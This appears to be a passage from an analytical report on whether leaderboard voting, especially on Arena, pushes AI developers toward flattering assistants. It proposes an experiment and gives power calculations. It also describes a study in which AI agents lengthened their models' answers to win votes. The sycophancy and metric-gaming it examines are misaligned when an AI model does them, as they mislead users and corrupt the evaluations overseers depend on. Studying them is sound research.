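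The July scores suggest how many points a strong model can lose by flattering less and still keep its rank. Claude Fable 5 led the board with 1509, and Google's best model had 1486. By the earlier rough estimate, a very positive tone is worth about 18 points more than a neutral one, so Claude Fable 5 could have lost all 18 and still been ahead of Google. TechCentral points out that the top ten were within roughly 30 points of one another, so a model in the middle of that group could lose far fewer points before its rank dropped. Better answers can also make up for votes lost by flattering less, so a stable rank doesn't show that flattery wins no votes.

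Google's models could be used to check the relationship in the other direction. After Argon, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) places first among the more expensive models on Arena's chart of price against performance. Repeating AA-PersonalityBench with Carbon would show whether Google had kept Argon's manner. If Carbon flattered users less than Argon and still did well with voters, Google would have less reason to think it needs to flatter them.

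### A company with no interest in Arena

If a company with no interest in Arena released a flattering assistant, that would show that an assistant can flatter users without its maker pursuing a high rank. The assistants from 2022 already show this for sycophancy, since they came before Arena existed. A current example would show that it is still true now that the rankings matter commercially.

Finding a suitable company is difficult. It would have to ignore Arena when training models, choosing which version to release and setting goals for its staff. A company that tests few private variants can still train on public Arena data or use automatic tests that imitate the site. The company would also have to avoid training on example answers from assistants built by companies that care about their rank, because its model could inherit flattery from them.

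Even if a company clearly ignored Arena and its assistant still flattered users, that wouldn't show how much leaderboard pressure adds to flattery at other companies. For example, the assistant might flatter users in 30% of its answers, but that figure might have been 45% if the same company had been under leaderboard pressure.

Finding no flattering assistants from companies that ignore Arena would show much less than finding one. There may be only two or three such companies, so the result could be chance. If 70% of assistants would be noticeably flattering without any leaderboard pressure, two independent companies would still both have restrained assistants about 9% of the time. The companies that ignore Arena may also be the ones that sell to businesses or train against sycophancy, and either of these could explain the restraint instead of the lack of leaderboard pressure.

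## An experiment that would separate the causes

Comparing companies can't isolate the leaderboard's effect, because they differ in too many other ways. A researcher who trains the models can instead change one thing at a time. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on flattery with real voters, though two studies come close.

### One checkpoint and three sets of judges

The experiment starts from a single SFT checkpoint, preferably one trained on answers written by people, so that it hasn't learned flattery from an older assistant. The researcher trains some copies of it on hired raters' comparisons, some on Arena votes and some on side-by-side choices by users of a chat product. The original checkpoint, with no further training, is the baseline. Every trained copy gets the same training method, number of comparisons and limit on how far it can move from the checkpoint.

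Training can make a model more sycophantic even if the votes contain no preference for flattery. This happened with OLMo 3, whose training pairs were labelled by model size. The experiment should therefore train a few extra copies of the model on the same pairs with winners chosen at random, which would show the effect of the additional training without anyone's preferences.

The experiment also has to imitate the choice of which version to release. For each source of comparisons, the researcher trains ten candidates with slightly different settings, then picks one by an Arena-like score and one by a neutral quality score. The Arena-like score comes from new votes by Arena visitors, adjusted for style as on the real site. For the neutral score, an editor removes the compliments from the answers, and experts judge whether the edited answers are correct and useful. If the experts saw the compliments,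 they might reward them too, and the experiment would understate the effect of choosing by votes.

Finally, the chosen models answer new prompts, and several graders count how often each model praises the user more than the situation warrants.

### The effects to estimate

Suppose that the checkpoint flatters in 40% of its answers and that the experiment gives these invented results:

| Source of comparisons | Chosen by neutral quality | Chosen by Arena-like score |
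|---|---|---|
| Hired raters | 50% | 53% |
| Arena votes | 52% | 59% |
| Product feedback | 56% | 61% |

The effect of training on Arena votes instead of hired raters' comparisons is the average difference between their rows:

effect of source = ((52 − 50) + (59 − 53)) / 2 = 4 points

The effect of selection is the average difference between the columns:

effect of selection = ((53 − 50) + (59 − 52) + (61 − 56)) / 3 = 5 points

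The interaction shows whether selection matters more after training on Arena votes than after training on raters' comparisons:

interaction = (59 − 52) − (53 − 50) = 4 points

In this example, training on hired raters' preferences raises flattery by 10 points without a leaderboard. Switching to Arena votes for both training and selection would add 9 more points, of which 2 come from the training change alone, 3 from the selection change alone and 4 from combining them. Product feedback produces more flattery than Arena votes in both columns, so a developer who replaced Arena with its own users' choices would get a more flattering model.

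An interaction like this could occur if training on Arena votes made the ten candidates differ more in how much they flatter, since selection can only act on differences between them. The interaction would be negative if that training made all ten equally effusive.

### Why everyone must judge the same answers

Existing datasets can't show whether Arena visitors like flattery more than hired raters do, because the two groups judge answers to different questions. Suppose both groups prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time on personal questions and 50% of the time on everything else. If personal questions make up 40% of Arena prompts but only 10% of the raters' prompts, flattering answers will win 54% of votes on Arena and 51% among the raters. Arena visitors will seem to like flattery more, even though the two groups have identical tastes.

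The researcher can avoid this by collecting prompts from Arena visitors and product users, using the SFT checkpoint to generate two answers to each, and showing the same pairs to all three groups. The training sets then differ only in which answer won.

Votes may also depend on whether the judge wrote the prompt, as Shapira and colleagues suspect. To test this, the researcher would compare votes by the people who wrote the prompts with votes by other Arena visitors on the same pairs of responses. The researcher would then compare those other visitors' votes with hired raters' votes to measure the effect of who votes.

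Arena has collected both kinds of vote before, though only for video. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), its video leaderboards once counted votes from people who hadn't written the prompt and had a separate category for votes by the prompt's writer. Arena dropped the category in March 2026, after limiting voting to prompt writers.

Some pairs should consist of an answer and a copy with the compliments removed. The two versions would be equally correct and nearly equal in length, so the complimentary version's win rate in each group would directly measure that group's taste for flattery.

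Return visits don't fit this design, because they depend on weeks of use, not on a single pair of answers. Testing them would require giving each candidate to a different group of users for a month or more. That trial would be harder to justify, since the researcher would expect some candidates to be bad for vulnerable people.

### How many prompts and training runs

The number of test prompts depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two flattery rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the usual approximation for the number in each arm is

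n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 prompts per arm by this formula, or about 1,570 by a slightly more exact version. Detecting a rise of only 2 points would take about 9,800 per arm.

The interaction is harder to detect because it combines four rates, each with its own error. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes roughly 3,140 prompts in each of the four arms. Giving every arm the same prompts reduces the number needed, since some prompts elicit flattery from any model. If the arms' results on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, about half as many prompts would be enough.

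Each arm of the experiment needs several training runs, and testing more prompts can't make up for having too few. Two models trained on the same data can still differ in how much they flatter, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. If the flattery rate varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, detecting a 5-point effect takes about eight runs per arm, each tested on its own 1,570 prompts. If the standard deviation is 1 point, three runs per arm are enough. A pilot study would have to measure this variation first.

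Each run in this count is a full set of ten candidates, so eight runs for each of the three sources means training 240 models. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents trained assistants from the same 30-billion-parameter base model, and people then voted on the results. One agent, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, produced a working assistant with 19 GPU-hours, or 19 hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 240 models would take 4,560 GPU-hours, fewer than the 6,905 that the ten agents used in the first stage of the study. Collecting the votes would probably cost more than training the models.

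### The nearest existing experiments

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for about 1,300 steps each. The versions took 0%, 30% and 70% of their training examples from Arena battles and the rest from Cohere's own collection. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to ArenaHard's 500 prompts with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
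|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The jump in win rate from 23.5% to 42.7% is far too large to be due to chance in which 500 prompts ArenaHard contains. The further rise to 49.9% is less certain, at a little over twice its standard error. Only one model was trained at each level, so we don't know how much the win rates would vary between repeated runs.

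LMArena objects to presenting the 112% relative gain as a gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with no human votes. The objection is fair. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with the public ranking, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. Their experiment supports a large improvement on Arena's type of question, but it does not show how many places the model would have climbed on the site.

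The experiment has more serious gaps as a test of flattery. Apart from ArenaHard, the researchers measured only MMLU, a multiple-choice test that gives a model no opportunity to praise anyone. They also used SFT rather than preference training. The prompts changed along with the answers, and familiarity with the questions may explain some of the gain. In the researchers' sample of Arena traffic, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Running a flattery test on the same three models would be an easy first step.

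The study by Huang and colleagues did use human votes. In its second stage, each AI agent received 213 to 276 battles involving the model it had trained, and had three more days to improve that model. After adjustment for style, eight of the ten models gained rating points relative to NVIDIA's own assistant. The median gain was 28 points.

Some agents concluded that longer answers win more votes. One decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and rewrote its model's instructions and training answers to encourage longer replies. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from a median of 61 tokens per answer to 508 and gained 172 points. But the model trained by GPT-6 Astra shortened its answers from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed near the top, so the votes didn't push every developer toward the same style.

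The study had no group of agents that got three more days but no votes, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't measure flattery either, but they have released the models that the agents submitted, so someone else could. With ten before-and-after pairs, a test would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average rise in flattery of 5 points if the standard deviation of the changes across agents were also 5 points. Without the control group, it would still be hard to attribute that rise to the votes.

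### When Arena changed its default ranking

Arena changed what it rewards when it made style control the default, which Huang and colleagues date to May 2025. They list the original four features, which don't include tone. From then on, a model gained little or nothing in the default ranking from longer or more heavily formatted answers, but it could still gain from a tone that voters liked.

LMArena already had a method for adjusting for tone when it left tone out of the default, having published its analysis of tone and emoji only weeks earlier, on 22 April. The changelog, which begins in July 2025, lists no later addition of tone to the default, though it does list other corrections. In May 2026, Arena began adjusting one new type of battle for voters' bias toward the answer on the left, and for the advantage of a model whose maker had also written the earlier part of the conversation.

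The change still reduced the reward for flattery. By the earlier rough estimate, style control cuts the advantage of a very positive tone by about a third, from 28 points to 18, and removes nearly all of the reward for formatting.

Voters' tastes could have stayed the same after the change in May 2025. On Compar:IA, a French site similar to Arena, *What Wins a Vote* (2026) found that bold text was associated with 20% higher odds of winning, or 11% after adjustment for length and language. Training directly on votes would still teach a model to use bold text, while a developer who watches the default ranking would have less reason to encourage it. The change could therefore help separate these two routes from each other and from the public reaction to GPT-4o's flattery a few weeks earlier.

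| Main influence on developers | Formatting in later models | Flattery in later models |
|---|---|---|
| The default ranking | Falls sharply | Falls slightly, or rises if developers turn to tone instead |
| The votes themselves | Little change | Little change |
| Complaints about GPT-4o | Little change | Falls |

No published study seems to have measured flattery in models from before and after the change. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations from 17 April to 25 July 2025, a period that spans the change. These could be a starting point, but most of the models in them were probably trained before developers could react, so a proper test would need at least another year of data.

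One later model suggests that long, formatted answers survived. When Huang and colleagues applied style control to their votes in October 2026, NVIDIA's assistant lost 88 points. Some of its opponents wrote very short answers, which exaggerates the loss, and there is no figure for an earlier NVIDIA model. Still, NVIDIA released this model with that style more than a year after the style stopped helping in Arena's default ranking. NVIDIA may simply think that users like it.

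Other events make May 2025 a poor date for a clean comparison. The change came within weeks of the Maverick controversy and the GPT-4o rollback. According to LMArena, Arena also relaunched its site with a new design that month. The relaunch may have changed who voted and what they asked. Any of these events could have caused a drop in flattery afterward.

Arena's search leaderboard offers a partial check. In August 2025, Arena made the ranking without style control the default there, because style seemed to affect votes on search answers differently. If companies follow the default ranking, their search models should have kept more formatting than their chat models. But answers with citations need a different layout, so the comparison would have to track how each type of model changed over time.

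### What only internal records could show

Neither design can show why managers made their choices. The training experiment could show that Arena votes make a model more flattering, but not whether OpenAI or Google uses them. A fall in formatting after May 2025 would suggest that someone at a company was following the ranking, but not whether that person had any say over the model's personality.

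The most useful internal records would list every candidate for release with its Arena score, A/B test result and expert ratings, along with the version the company chose. Releases where different candidates did best on different measures would be especially informative. Suppose the Arena scores and A/B tests had different winners in eight releases. A company equally likely to follow either measure would have a 1 in 256 chance of following Arena all eight times.

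Messages about training would help too. Messages sent before a release are more reliable than interviews after a scandal, when managers have reason to claim the most respectable motive. But if the Arena score and the A/B test favoured the same version every time, even complete records of these decisions might not show which of the two managers cared about.
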